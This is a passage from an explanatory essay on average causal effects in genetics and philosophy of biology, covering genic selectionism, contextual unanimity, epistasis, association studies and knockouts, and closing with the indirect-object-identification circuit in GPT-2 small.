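In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended genic selectionism by arguing that selection nearly always depends on context. Dark wings help a moth on sooty bark and harm it on pale bark, yet nobody denies that selection acts on wing colour. An allele's environment includes the other allele in the pair, so heterozygote superiority is another case where a trait helps in some environments and not in others.

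Sterelny and Kitcher divided the allele copies into two groups, those paired with an S and those paired with an A. The invented fitnesses are 1 for A and 0.2 for S in the first group, and 0.9 for A and 1 for S in the second. Each allele now has a steady effect within each group, and the description includes only alleles and their surroundings. In 1990 they and C. Kenneth Waters, who had argued that genes are difference makers, wrote that the search for the real unit of selection was "an exercise in muddled metaphysics".

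Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, replied that these scores are simply the genotype fitnesses. An A with an S for a partner scores 1 because AS individuals have a fitness of 1. She added that Sterelny and Kitcher give no principled way to tell when a biologist can ignore the partner, so the biologist has to discover how the alleles interact before writing the description in terms of genes. As Lloyd points out, even Williams wrote in 1992 that selection must always act on physical entities, which could be anything from molecules to ecosystems.

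Sterelny and Kitcher can answer that two descriptions may be equally good even if biologists have to work out one of them first. That seems fair, but their version has a separate score for each allele with each partner, so it loses the single score per allele that made Williams's proposal so simple. It also becomes awkward over a whole life cycle, because most models of sexual reproduction have to switch back and forth between alleles and genotypes, as Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008) showed in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*. When both homozygotes die, the share of heterozygotes goes from a half to 1 and back to a half in every generation, but this cycle doesn't appear in the allele frequencies, which stay at 0.5 throughout.

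### Do the two models make different predictions?

Both sides had assumed that the genic model, which uses allele fitnesses, and the genotypic model, which uses genotype fitnesses, predict the same changes in allele frequency. Brandon and Nijhout argued in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* (2006) that the predictions differ. Their argument depends on *drift*, the change in allele frequencies that occurs because chance affects which individuals leave offspring. Drift is stronger in small populations.

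In Brandon and Nijhout's main example, heterozygotes have a fitness of 1 and both homozygotes have a fitness of 1 − s, with s = 0.5. They avoided s = 1, where both homozygotes die, because the survivors would then always be heterozygotes, leaving no room for drift. With s = 0.5, the population settles where each allele has a frequency of 0.5, and selection tends to bring it back if drift moves it away. At exactly 0.5, however, the alleles have equal fitness, so Brandon and Nijhout argued that a genic selectionist must expect only drift at that point. A genotypic model correctly includes selection there, and they therefore claimed to have decisively refuted genic selectionism.

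They judged the balance between selection and drift by a rule of thumb. If N is the population size, selection dominates when 4Ns is at least 10, and drift dominates when it is 0.1 or less. For 1,000 organisms and s = 0.5, 4Ns is 2,000. For the genic model they replaced s with s*, the proportional difference in fitness between the two alleles, which is

s* = s(2p − 1) / (1 − s + ps).

This is zero at p = 0.5, so 4Ns* is zero too.

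The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2011) that Brandon and Nijhout had changed the quantity without changing the cut-offs. Suppose someone defines "much faster" as a difference of at least 1 kilometre per hour. In miles per hour, the cut-off becomes 0.62. Anyone who kept it at 1 would disagree with others about which differences count as "much faster", even though they all agreed about the speeds. Since s* depends on allele frequency, its cut-offs must too. At p = 0.501 in the population of 1,000, 4Ns* is about 5.3, which falls in Brandon and Nijhout's middle range, where neither process dominates. With the converted cut-offs, selection dominates easily, as it does in the genotypic model. At exactly p = 0.5, the converted cut-offs don't determine which process dominates, which is a gap in the genic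 model but not a false prediction.

If drift carries the frequency of one allele from 0.50 to 0.52, its fitness becomes 0.74 and the other allele's becomes 0.76, so its expected frequency in the next generation is about 0.513. A biologist can calculate this from either the allele fitnesses or the genotype fitnesses. If the gene made no difference to fitness, the expected frequency would stay at 0.52. A genic selectionist who knows how the allele fitnesses change with frequency will therefore predict the return toward 0.50, but one who measured them only at 0.50, found them equal and assumed they would stay equal will not.

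Weinberger's reply therefore seems to rebut the claim of a refutation, but he still considers the genotypic model more informative. Even knowing an allele's fitness at every frequency may not be enough to determine the underlying biology. Weinberger cites work by Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei on an allele fitness curve that could come from heterozygote superiority or from genotypes whose own fitnesses change with frequency.

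### Smoking and the lucky minority

Sober and Lewontin's argument relied on a view about causes in general. They held that selection favours a property only if it is beneficial in every causally relevant context. Philosophers had proposed a similar condition, *contextual unanimity*, for all causes that work by changing probabilities. It requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every set of background circumstances or, in a weaker version, never to lower it. The weaker version allows a cause to have no effect in some circumstances, so it would fit the gene with a suppressor, but neither version fits S.

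The philosopher John Dupré attacked this condition in 1984 with an example about smoking. Suppose that smoking makes lung cancer 12 times as likely on average, but lowers the risk for a few people with an unusual physical constitution (a rare gene, in most retellings). Contextual unanimity then implies that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer either, and Dupré said that philosophy would then have vindicated the tobacco industry's apologists.

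He proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a *fair sample*, one that has the same mixture of other relevant factors as the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* writes the condition as

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C and B) × P(B),

where C is the cause, E is the effect, and the sums run over the background contexts B. In other words, the average effect of C has to be positive. Suppose that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from 1% to 12% in most people and lowers it from 1% to 0.5% in those with the gene. If one person in a thousand has the gene, smoking raises the risk by 10.99 percentage points on average, compared with 11 if nobody has it. About 96% of people would need the gene before the average effect disappeared.

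Ellery Eells defended contextual unanimity in *Probabilistic Causality* (1987). He held that a causal claim involves a cause, an effect and a particular population. On his view, smoking causes cancer among people without the gene, prevents it among people with the gene, and is a "mixed" factor, neither positive nor negative, in the two groups together. He also described a case in which smoking protects people who exercise against heart attacks and harms those who don't. On Dupré's account, whether smoking causes heart attacks would then depend on how many people exercise. Eells found this unacceptable and called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

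In a rejoinder also titled *Probabilistic Causality*, Dupré (1990) accepted the consequence. Smoking might have prevented heart disease if human biochemistry had been different, and he saw no reason why people's habits should matter less than their biochemistry. A factor can cause an effect in a population but prevent it in part of that population, so learning about the exception adds to the original claim without refuting it.

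Dupré also raised two practical objections to contextual unanimity. A controlled experiment measures only an average effect, so under contextual unanimity it would provide almost no evidence about what causes what, yet such experiments are the clearest evidence for causes that anyone has. The number of contexts also doubles with each relevant yes-or-no factor, so 31 factors, a number Dupré thought plausible for heart attacks, make about two billion contexts. Many of these would contain nobody. If only the occupied ones count, the birth of a single baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

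According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the two philosophers disagreed mainly about how to use the word "cause". They agreed about which factors are relevant to cancer and in which groups. In 1991, Eells even adopted the difference between Dupré's two sums as a measure of a factor's average causal significance.

In *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), Weinberger thinks the mistake was not only one of vocabulary. Eells had argued that a cause must work in every context, because an average might come from a spurious correlation, as with the "chopstick gene". Weinberger replies that spurious correlation and variation across contexts are separate problems. Suppose that exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 0.2 in people with a family history of it and by 0.1 in everyone else, and that a quarter of the population has that history. The average effect is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1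 = 0.125. As long as nothing else distorts the comparison between exercisers and non-exercisers, a representative sample gives this number even if the researchers never ask about family history. The average is a real effect of exercise, even though the effect varies from person to person.

### Fixing the population

Dupré and Eells agreed that causal claims of this kind hold relative to a population, which considerably weakens one of Sober and Lewontin's arguments. Allele fitnesses change when frequencies change, but the effect of smoking also changes when people take up exercise. "S has higher average fitness than A where 1% of alleles are S" is a legitimate causal claim, and it doesn't conflict with the opposite claim about a population where 30% are S. But selection keeps changing the population, so while S is spreading, a claim that was accurate for the parents is slightly inaccurate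 for their children.

Their case in which both homozygotes die is much stronger. The alleles in that population have equal average fitness, yet half of its members die because of their genotypes. Specifying the population more carefully doesn't remove the conflict between those deaths and the conclusion that no selection is taking place. Equal averages don't mean that the gene has no effect, as with the gene in the previous section whose average effect was zero at one frequency.

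The one-way calculation from genotypes to alleles is also unaffected. The two populations with allele fitnesses of 0.5, one with selection and one without, both have p = 0.5. To tell them apart, a biologist has to compare survival among the three genotypes or watch what happens when p changes.

Sterelny and Kitcher defend their view in the same way that Eells handles the smokers. They divide the alleles by which allele each is paired with until each has a steady effect, just as Eells divides people by whether they have the gene. Both divisions are legitimate, but each requires knowing where the effect reverses. Contextual unanimity is therefore a weak test of whether something is a cause, since anyone who keeps dividing can nearly always reach a group in which the effect goes one way. It is still a useful test of whether the effect reverses in some of the groups being averaged.

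Even a causal claim about a well-chosen population doesn't establish what caused an outcome in one of its members. Sober writes that smoking's causing heart attacks in Harry's population is neither necessary nor sufficient for Harry's smoking to have caused his heart attack.

Dividing the population also does not separate effects that occur together in one person. In a standard example, which Weinberger takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, through a chemical that they produce in the blood. But they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects were equally strong in every woman, the average effect would be zero in every subgroup. A researcher would have to block one of these pathways, for example by studying women who cannot become pregnant, to find out that the pills affected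 the risk.

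## Gene interactions, knockouts and genome-wide association studies

The effect of one gene often depends on which versions of other genes are present, as with the grasshoppers' two chromosomes. Geneticists call this dependence *epistasis*, but they use the word for both a process inside an organism and a pattern in a population.

### Bateson's epistasis and Fisher's

*Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide* (Zhang, 2017) credits the geneticist William Bateson with coining the term "epistasis" in 1909. He and Reginald Punnett had crossed white-flowered sweet peas and got purple offspring. Purple pigment requires two enzymes that work one after the other, and each white parent lacked a different one, so the offspring inherited a working gene for each enzyme. When these offspring bred with each other, about 9 in 16 of the next generation were purple, because a plant has a 3/4 chance of inheriting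 at least one working copy of each gene, and 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

In *physiological epistasis*, the effect of changing one gene in an organism depends on which variants of other genes the organism has. It can exist in a single sweet pea plant.

Fisher used a similar word for a departure from additivity. *Statistical epistasis* is the part of the genetic variation in a trait that cannot be predicted by adding up the average effects of each organism's variants. It exists only relative to a population, and it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose one variant doubles a colony's growth, another triples it, and growth with both is 6 times normal. Adding the two increases predicts only 4 times normal, but on a logarithmic scale the effects add exactly.

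### A trait that needs two variants

Consider a trait that scores 1 in organisms with both variant A and variant B, and 0 in all others. This is the lamp that needs both switches. A occurs in a fraction p of the population and B in a fraction q, independently of each other. Let a be 1 if an organism has A and 0 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for B. The trait is then ab, which can be rewritten as

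ab = pq + q(a − p) + p(b − q) + (a − p)(b − q).

The first term is the population mean. The next two are the contributions of A and B, whose average effects are q and p. The last term is whatever the average effects miss. The terms are uncorrelated, so the trait's variance (the mean squared distance from its average) splits into

additive variance = q²p(1 − p) + p²q(1 − q)

interaction variance = p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

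| Frequency of each variant | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |

The mechanism is the same in every row. When 90% of organisms have B, gaining A nearly always produces the trait, so A looks like a gene that acts alone. When only 10% have B, gaining A usually does nothing. The few organisms with both variants then score 1, although the average effects predict only 0.19.

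If either variant were enough to produce the trait, the shares would be reversed: the additive share would be 95% at a frequency of 0.1 and 18% at 0.9. At 0.5 it is 67% under both mechanisms, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The row with the smallest additive share also has very little total variance, about a fifteenth as much as the bottom row. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that for many kinds of interaction, the frequencies at which the additive share is low tend to contribute little to the total variance. In the two-variant example, if p and q are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the additive variance averages 1/9 and the interaction variance 1/36, so 80% of the total is additive. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Hill and colleagues calculated that the sweet-pea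 pattern gives an additive share of 57% when all the alleles have a frequency of 0.5, and about 75% under a more realistic distribution in which most alleles are either rare or nearly universal. Most of the variance in a population can therefore be expected to be additive even when many genes interact.

### What an additive result leaves open

In *Genotypic Context and Epistasis in Individuals and Populations*, Sackton and Hartl (2016) describe the effects of genetic context in individuals and in populations as "distinct and sometimes contradictory". In the blogger senecio7's (2016) summary of their argument, high statistical epistasis always implies substantial physiological epistasis, because the interaction term is zero if the genes' effects simply add in every organism. But physiological epistasis can be pervasive and still produce almost no statistical epistasis, as when both variants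 have a frequency of 0.9.

Searches for interactions in human DNA have found very few. The Infinitesimal's blog post *Beneath the surface of the sum* cites a search among about 1,000 common variants in 3.6 million people that found no evidence of interactions affecting height. This result is useful for predicting height, but it's weak evidence about whether the genes work together in a growing bone. Positive findings also need careful interpretation. The same post describes a large set of apparent interactions affecting gene activity that turned out to come mostly from imperfect genetic markers and a flawed test.

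Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, add that the additive share is large partly because geneticists fit the additive model first and leave only the remainder for interactions. To see the effect in the two-variant example, suppose that the trait is really the sum a + b, and someone fits a model whose only term is "has both variants". At a frequency of 0.9, this mistaken model accounts for 95% of the variance, exactly as much as the additive model did when the trait required both variants.

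Huang and Mackay tried something similar on real data about human height. One of their models assumed that the rarer allele was always recessive, so that a single copy had no effect. Another assumed interactions between variants paired at random. By their best estimates, each accounted for more of the variance than the additive model. The random-pair result doesn't show that height depends on those pairs, so a large additive share doesn't show that genes act separately either.

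### Knocking out one gene and then two

Geneticists who work with yeast can build the combinations they need instead of waiting for them to appear in a population. They can *knock out* a gene by deleting or disabling it, and see whether the cell survives. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* reports that more than 80% of yeast genes are non-essential, meaning that the cell survives when any one of them is knocked out, and interprets this as a sign of extensive redundancy.

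When two genes are redundant, knocking out either one alone has no effect, even though the cell needs at least one of them. Ablation can similarly understate what an attention head contributes. A knockout may also be harmless because the gene matters only under conditions that the laboratory didn't test.

Knocking out a second gene can tell these cases apart. Zhang gives the usual measure of interaction as

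ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B,

where f_A and f_B are the growth rates of the two single mutants relative to normal yeast, and f_AB is that of the double mutant. If the single mutants grow at 0.9 and 0.8 of the normal rate, the expected rate for the double mutant is 0.72. A measured rate of 0.50 gives a negative interaction of −0.22. In the extreme case, *synthetic lethality*, the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both.

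In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo and colleagues (2016) made more than 23 million double mutants, covering most pairs of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, in which the double mutant did better than expected. These interactions occurred in only about 4% of the pairs but involved about 90% of all yeast genes. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as non-essential genes.

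A single negative interaction can have several explanations. The two genes may do the same job, or they may belong to separate pathways that make the same product. Costanzo and colleagues learned more by comparing each gene's full list of interactions with those of other genes. Genes with similar lists often turned out to belong to the same protein complex or pathway, so the researchers could use statistical measurements to identify candidate parts of a mechanism.

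Zhang notes that the map doesn't cover interactions between milder mutations that leave a gene partly working, and that yeast could have 10¹⁴ such interactions.

### Putting genes in order

Double mutants can also show which gene acts first. In mouse pigment cells, a receptor called MC1R turns on the production of dark pigment, and without it the cells make yellow pigment. The agouti protein blocks the receptor during part of a hair's growth, which gives the hair a yellow band. A mouse without working agouti protein is black, and a mouse without a working receptor is yellow.

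A mouse that lacks both the agouti protein and the receptor it blocks is yellow, like a mouse that lacks only the receptor. Losing agouti makes no difference when there is no receptor for it to block, so the receptor must act later in the pathway. If agouti acted later, the double mutant would be black, like a mouse that lacks only agouti. Geneticists can infer this order from coat colours alone, without knowing anything about the proteins. They could not infer it by measuring the average colour of the single mutants more precisely, because those colours would be the same under either order.

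The method requires single mutants that look different from each other. Sweet peas that lack either enzyme or both are white, so a geneticist can't use their color to work out the order in which the enzymes act. The geneticist has to look inside the pathway, for example by testing which chemical builds up in each mutant, much as we used the meter on the wire to tell the two lamp designs apart.

The geneticist also needs to know what kind of pathway the genes belong to. In the mouse pathway, one gene controls another, and the later gene determines the double mutant's colour. In a pathway that builds a substance step by step, an early block hides a later one because the material needed for the later step is never made.

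The interaction between genes can also depend on their alleles. Pale beach mice have an MC1R receptor that still partly works, so agouti can affect their colour, and the interaction differs from the one in the laboratory cross.

### Natural variants in yeast

Deleting genes shows how a cell can fail, but most differences between wild yeasts are subtler than a missing gene. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) crossed eight yeast strains from sources such as palm wine and oak bark and measured the growth of 9,344 descendants under ten conditions. Genetic differences accounted for at least 95% of the variation in growth in every condition, and additive effects accounted for between 38% and 76%.

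Interactions were common but weak. For each condition, the researchers took the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes. Of these 1,200 interactions, 687 were statistically significant, but the median one explained only 1.5% of the variance. Adding pairwise interactions to the additive models barely improved predictions, so the gap between the total and additive shares remains largely unexplained. The gap is widest in ordinary rich medium, where the additive share was 38%.

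An average effect can identify the right gene without identifying the mutation responsible. One of the strongest effects came from *GAL3*, a gene that helps to control the use of the sugar galactose. It explained 42% of the variation in growth on that sugar. Strains that had inherited the gene from either of two founders grew poorly. Those founders shared one DNA letter that the other six lacked, so that letter seemed the likely cause, but changing it back had no effect on growth. Each of the two founders had a different mutation elsewhere in *GAL3*, and either mutation was enough to disable the gene.

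### Thousands of small effects

Human geneticists cannot breed people for experiments, so they rely mainly on *genome-wide association studies*. They compare DNA from many thousands of people and test whether carriers of each common variant differ on average from non-carriers in some trait. The result for each variant is a slope like the one in Fisher's formula for the average effect.

Genome-wide association studies have found thousands of variants, most with very small effects. According to senecio7's notes on Sackton and Hartl, 697 variants associated with height together explained only about 20% of its heritability, the share of variation due to additive genetic effects. Including variants whose individual effects were too weak to detect reliably raised the figure to 80–90%. With so many variants involved, listing them doesn't explain how people grow.

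Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation in 2017 called the *omnigenic model*. In this model, a limited set of *core genes* acts directly on a trait. Many more *peripheral genes* affect it indirectly, by changing the activity of core genes through the cell's regulatory network. A gene active in the relevant tissue can therefore have some effect on the trait even if its main function is unrelated.

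The total effect of a peripheral gene on a trait is the sum of its effects along all routes to the trait. Suppose disabling the gene lowers one core gene's activity by 0.2 units and raises another's by 0.1, and each unit of activity adds 1 to the trait for the first core gene and 2 for the second. The two effects on the trait, −0.2 and +0.2, cancel, so an association study would find no association. A study of birth control pills could similarly miss two opposite effects on thrombosis.

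The omnigenic model is hard to use without knowing the paths that lead to the core genes. Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025) write in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* that both the core genes and these paths are unknown for most traits.

### Switching genes off to explain associations

Experiments on cells can supply some of the missing routes. In Perturb-seq, researchers turn down one gene in each cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (2025), Ota, Spence and colleagues combined Perturb-seq data from a leukaemia cell line with genetic data from the UK Biobank, a study of about half a million people. They used the Biobank data to estimate how having one broken copy of a gene affects the amount of haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells.

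The first gene examined was *HBA1*, which codes for part of the haemoglobin molecule. If turning down another gene reduces the activity of *HBA1*, people with a broken copy of that other gene should have less haemoglobin per cell. Across 9,498 genes, the effects in cells and in people were correlated as predicted (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷). With so many genes, a correlation of about 0.05 would reach that p-value on a standard test, so the overall match could be quite weak. The match was clearer among the ten genes with the largest effects on haemoglobin in people. Seven of them had a detectable effect on *HBA1* in the cells, all in the predicted direction.

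Ota and colleagues then sorted genes into 60 "programs", groups whose activity rises and falls together, and asked which programs each gene controls. One gene, *SUPT5H*, is linked to the blood disorder beta thalassemia. Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* reports that the gene boosts haemoglobin production while slowing both cell division and autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts. An average effect on haemoglobin could not have shown these three effects separately. Pritchard, who co-led the work, says they reinforce one another.

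This is still some way from a full mechanism. The measurements in cells are themselves average effects, and each records the total influence of one gene on another. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that turning down one gene may change another directly or through a chain of others, and proposes a model for separating the direct links. The results also depend on the type of cell. The leukaemia cells resemble the precursors of red blood cells, and Ota and colleagues found almost no match between their data and the genetics of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Because the experiment turned down only one gene per cell, it could not reveal redundancy between two genes.

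### Why different studies rank different genes first

The genes that geneticists often begin with, those ranked highest in an association study, needn't have the largest effects. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, compared two kinds of study for 209 traits. One tested common variants separately, and the other, a *burden test*, pooled the rare variants that break each gene. Of the 1,852 genes identified in the burden tests, only 480 (26%) were in the regions ranked highest in the studies of common variants.

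For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd by significance in the study of common variants. The region around *HHIP* ranked third in the study of common variants, but the gene had almost no signal in the burden test. Both genes have a plausible role in bone growth.

A burden test ranks genes by the strength of statistical evidence, which grows with γ² × f(1 − f), where γ is the effect of breaking the gene and f is the frequency of broken copies. A gene with an effect of 2 and a frequency of 1 in 10,000 scores about 0.0004. A gene with half the effect but ten times the frequency scores about 0.001, so it ranks higher.

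Natural selection makes this common, because breaking a gene that affects many traits usually harms survival or reproduction, so broken copies stay rare. Spence and colleagues conclude that burden tests favour genes that mainly affect the trait under study over genes with the largest effects on it. The tests also favour long genes, because mutations can break them in more places. Studies of common variants can detect genes with many functions through variants that change a gene's activity in only one tissue. But their rankings also depend on chance, because genetic drift makes some variants more common than others.

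### Predicting without a pathway

A cattle breeder can predict a trait in the next generation without knowing the pathway behind it, even when many genes affect it. The breeder multiplies the parents' advantage over the herd average by the trait's heritability. Hill and colleagues give an average heritability of 0.31 for the weight beef cattle gain after weaning. If the chosen parents gained 20 kilograms more than the herd average, their calves should gain about 6.2 kilograms more than that average.

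Twin studies also support averages. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share half of each other's additive effects but only a quarter of the effects that depend on a pair of genes. If genes alone made twins similar, identical twins would be twice as similar as fraternal twins under additive effects and four times as similar under pairwise interactions. Across 86 traits, Hill and colleagues found average correlations of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of almost exactly two to one.

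A shared upbringing complicates this, because it makes both kinds of twins more alike and can hide interactions. The Infinitesimal gives the example of school performance, which had a correlation of 0.86 in identical twins and 0.49 in fraternal twins. The standard calculation attributes 74% of the variation to additive effects and 12% to the shared environment. But 20% additive effects, 35% interactions and 30% shared environment would produce nearly the same correlations. Hill and colleagues thought it unlikely that such influences would cancel almost exactly across many traits. That is reasonable for the average trait, but they could still cancel in any one trait.

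Average genetic effects can also predict disease risk in people who already have a high risk from a single mutation. A *polygenic score* adds up the average effects of all the variants a person carries. In data that The Infinitesimal cites, the score predicted breast cancer about equally well in women with and without a damaging mutation in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, genes that help to repair DNA. Each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.44 in carriers and 1.57 in non-carriers, a difference well within chance. The score could have done worse in carriers, because their cancers might have depended on different genes from everyone else's.

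Over many generations, interactions can matter more. The response to selection speeds up as variants become common if they tend to strengthen one another in the direction selection favours, and slows down if they weaken one another. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* (Hemani, Knott and Haley, 2013) also argues that most of the genetic variance that persists under selection is non-additive. The breeder can allow for changes in the response by remeasuring heritability as the herd changes.

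Changing a particular individual is riskier. *The Infinitesimal* simulated people whose level of a trait, such as cholesterol, depended on interacting variants, and tried to lower it by disabling the variant in each person that raised the trait most on average. This generally worked when many of the interacting variants were common, but often raised the trait when they were all rare.

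## A circuit in GPT-2: attention heads chosen by their average effect

Researchers study attention heads in language models much as geneticists study yeast genes, by deleting one or two at a time to find out what they do. The best-known result is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still test new methods on this circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task *indirect object identification*.

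Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Here, Mary and John stand for all the names. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues subtracted John's logit from Mary's. This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. Mary's logit was higher than John's on 99.3% of the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because its scoring is stricter, since Mary can be more likely than John but less likely than a third word.

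### The activation patching score

Let s(x) be the model's output score on prompt x, here the logit difference, and let a(x′) be the replacement for head A's activation, taken from a second prompt, x′. The *activation patching score* is the patched output minus the clean output:

Δ(x) = s(x | do(A = a(x′))) − s(x).

The score for a dataset of N prompts is the average effect, [Δ(x₁) + … + Δ(x_N)] / N. If patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0 on one prompt and from 4.0 to 2.5 on another, the two effects are −0.5 and −1.5, and their average is −1.

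For the second prompt, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the head loses the information the task depends on.

Each head adds its output to a running total for each token, and the model computes the logits from the final total. A head can therefore affect the answer directly, through what it adds, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Ordinary patching mixes these effects. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to measure the effect of a sending head on one chosen receiver, such as a later head or the logits:

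1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's activation.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its activation on the second prompt and every other head held at its original activation. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

The change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures the importance of that path.

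### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and tried all 144 heads as senders. Only a few made a large difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then made the first three heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that influence which tokens those three attend to. They repeated the procedure until they reached the first layer. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

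| Class | Heads | Attends to | Adds to the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The token just before | What that token was |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The first "John", from the second | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | The token after the first "John", from the second | Where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The second "John", from the end | A signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
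| Name mover | 3 | "Mary", from the end | The name "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "Mary", from the end | The opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | The name, mostly when name movers are missing |

On this account, the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. ("S" stands for "subject", which is John.)

At every stage, heads were chosen for the list by their average effect on the logit difference. This makes each one a statistical unit for this set of prompts, but the entries in the last two columns of the table require different evidence.

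### What the heads read and write

The evidence is best for the name movers. On average, 59% of their attention went to "Mary", and the more attention they gave to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81). To test the heads without the attention step, Wang and colleagues took the model's early activations for a name, passed them through the weights that determine a head's output, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens whose logits this output raised most. For the name movers, it was in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This copying score is a percentage of 1,000 cases, so it is also a kind of average, but it tests whether a head performs a particular operation, which a head could fail to do even if it had a large effect on the logit difference.

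Wang and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads by separating two messages that they might send, one about which name to avoid and one about which position. They built prompts in which one or both messages were reversed and patched in the heads' activations from those prompts. Reversing the position message changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, reversing the name message changed it to 1.77, and reversing both changed it to −3.16. The model then preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. A simple sum fits these results well:

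logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each message counts as +1 if it is intact and −1 if it is reversed. These results are averages too, but they come from interventions chosen to tell two accounts of the heads apart, which is what Hu and colleagues recommend for establishing a causal role.

The evidence for the earlier classes is weaker. The two main duplicate token heads also attend to repeated tokens in random text, so their behaviour isn't limited to these sentences, but Wang and colleagues left out some checks for lack of time. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but nobody had worked out how they send a position instead.

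The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out a name because it occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose John more often. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John's gift, the model gave John a higher probability than Mary on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in the same place reduced such errors to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in a way their account doesn't cover.

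### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the whole circuit by three standards. To test *faithfulness*, they set every head outside the circuit to its mean activation on prompts with three unrelated names. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

The test compares two averages, so a circuit that scored 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too low on the other half would match the model exactly. The test also gives little reason to prefer the full circuit to a smaller one. A version with about half the heads, which omitted all the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's average, while the full circuit differed from it by 0.46.

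*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. Suppose that a model has two identical subcircuits and gives the right answer if either works. One of them is perfectly faithful by itself. But if researchers remove it from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left and the model still gives the right answer. Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for the removed heads, the incompleteness score is

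|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This score was small when Wang and colleagues removed a random set of heads or a whole class of heads. They then searched for sets with high scores by adding one head at a time, and found some that scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what their heads had in common.

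The *minimality* test requires every head to have an effect when some other set of heads is missing. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient. For two of the backup heads, the effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference, and the researchers had to choose a suitable set of other heads to remove first.

The circuit also leaves out the *MLP*, the second block in each layer. Knocking out any one MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together lowered the average logit difference to −1.1. Testing MLPs only one at a time would therefore have wrongly suggested that the later ones hardly matter.

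### Backup heads and self-repair

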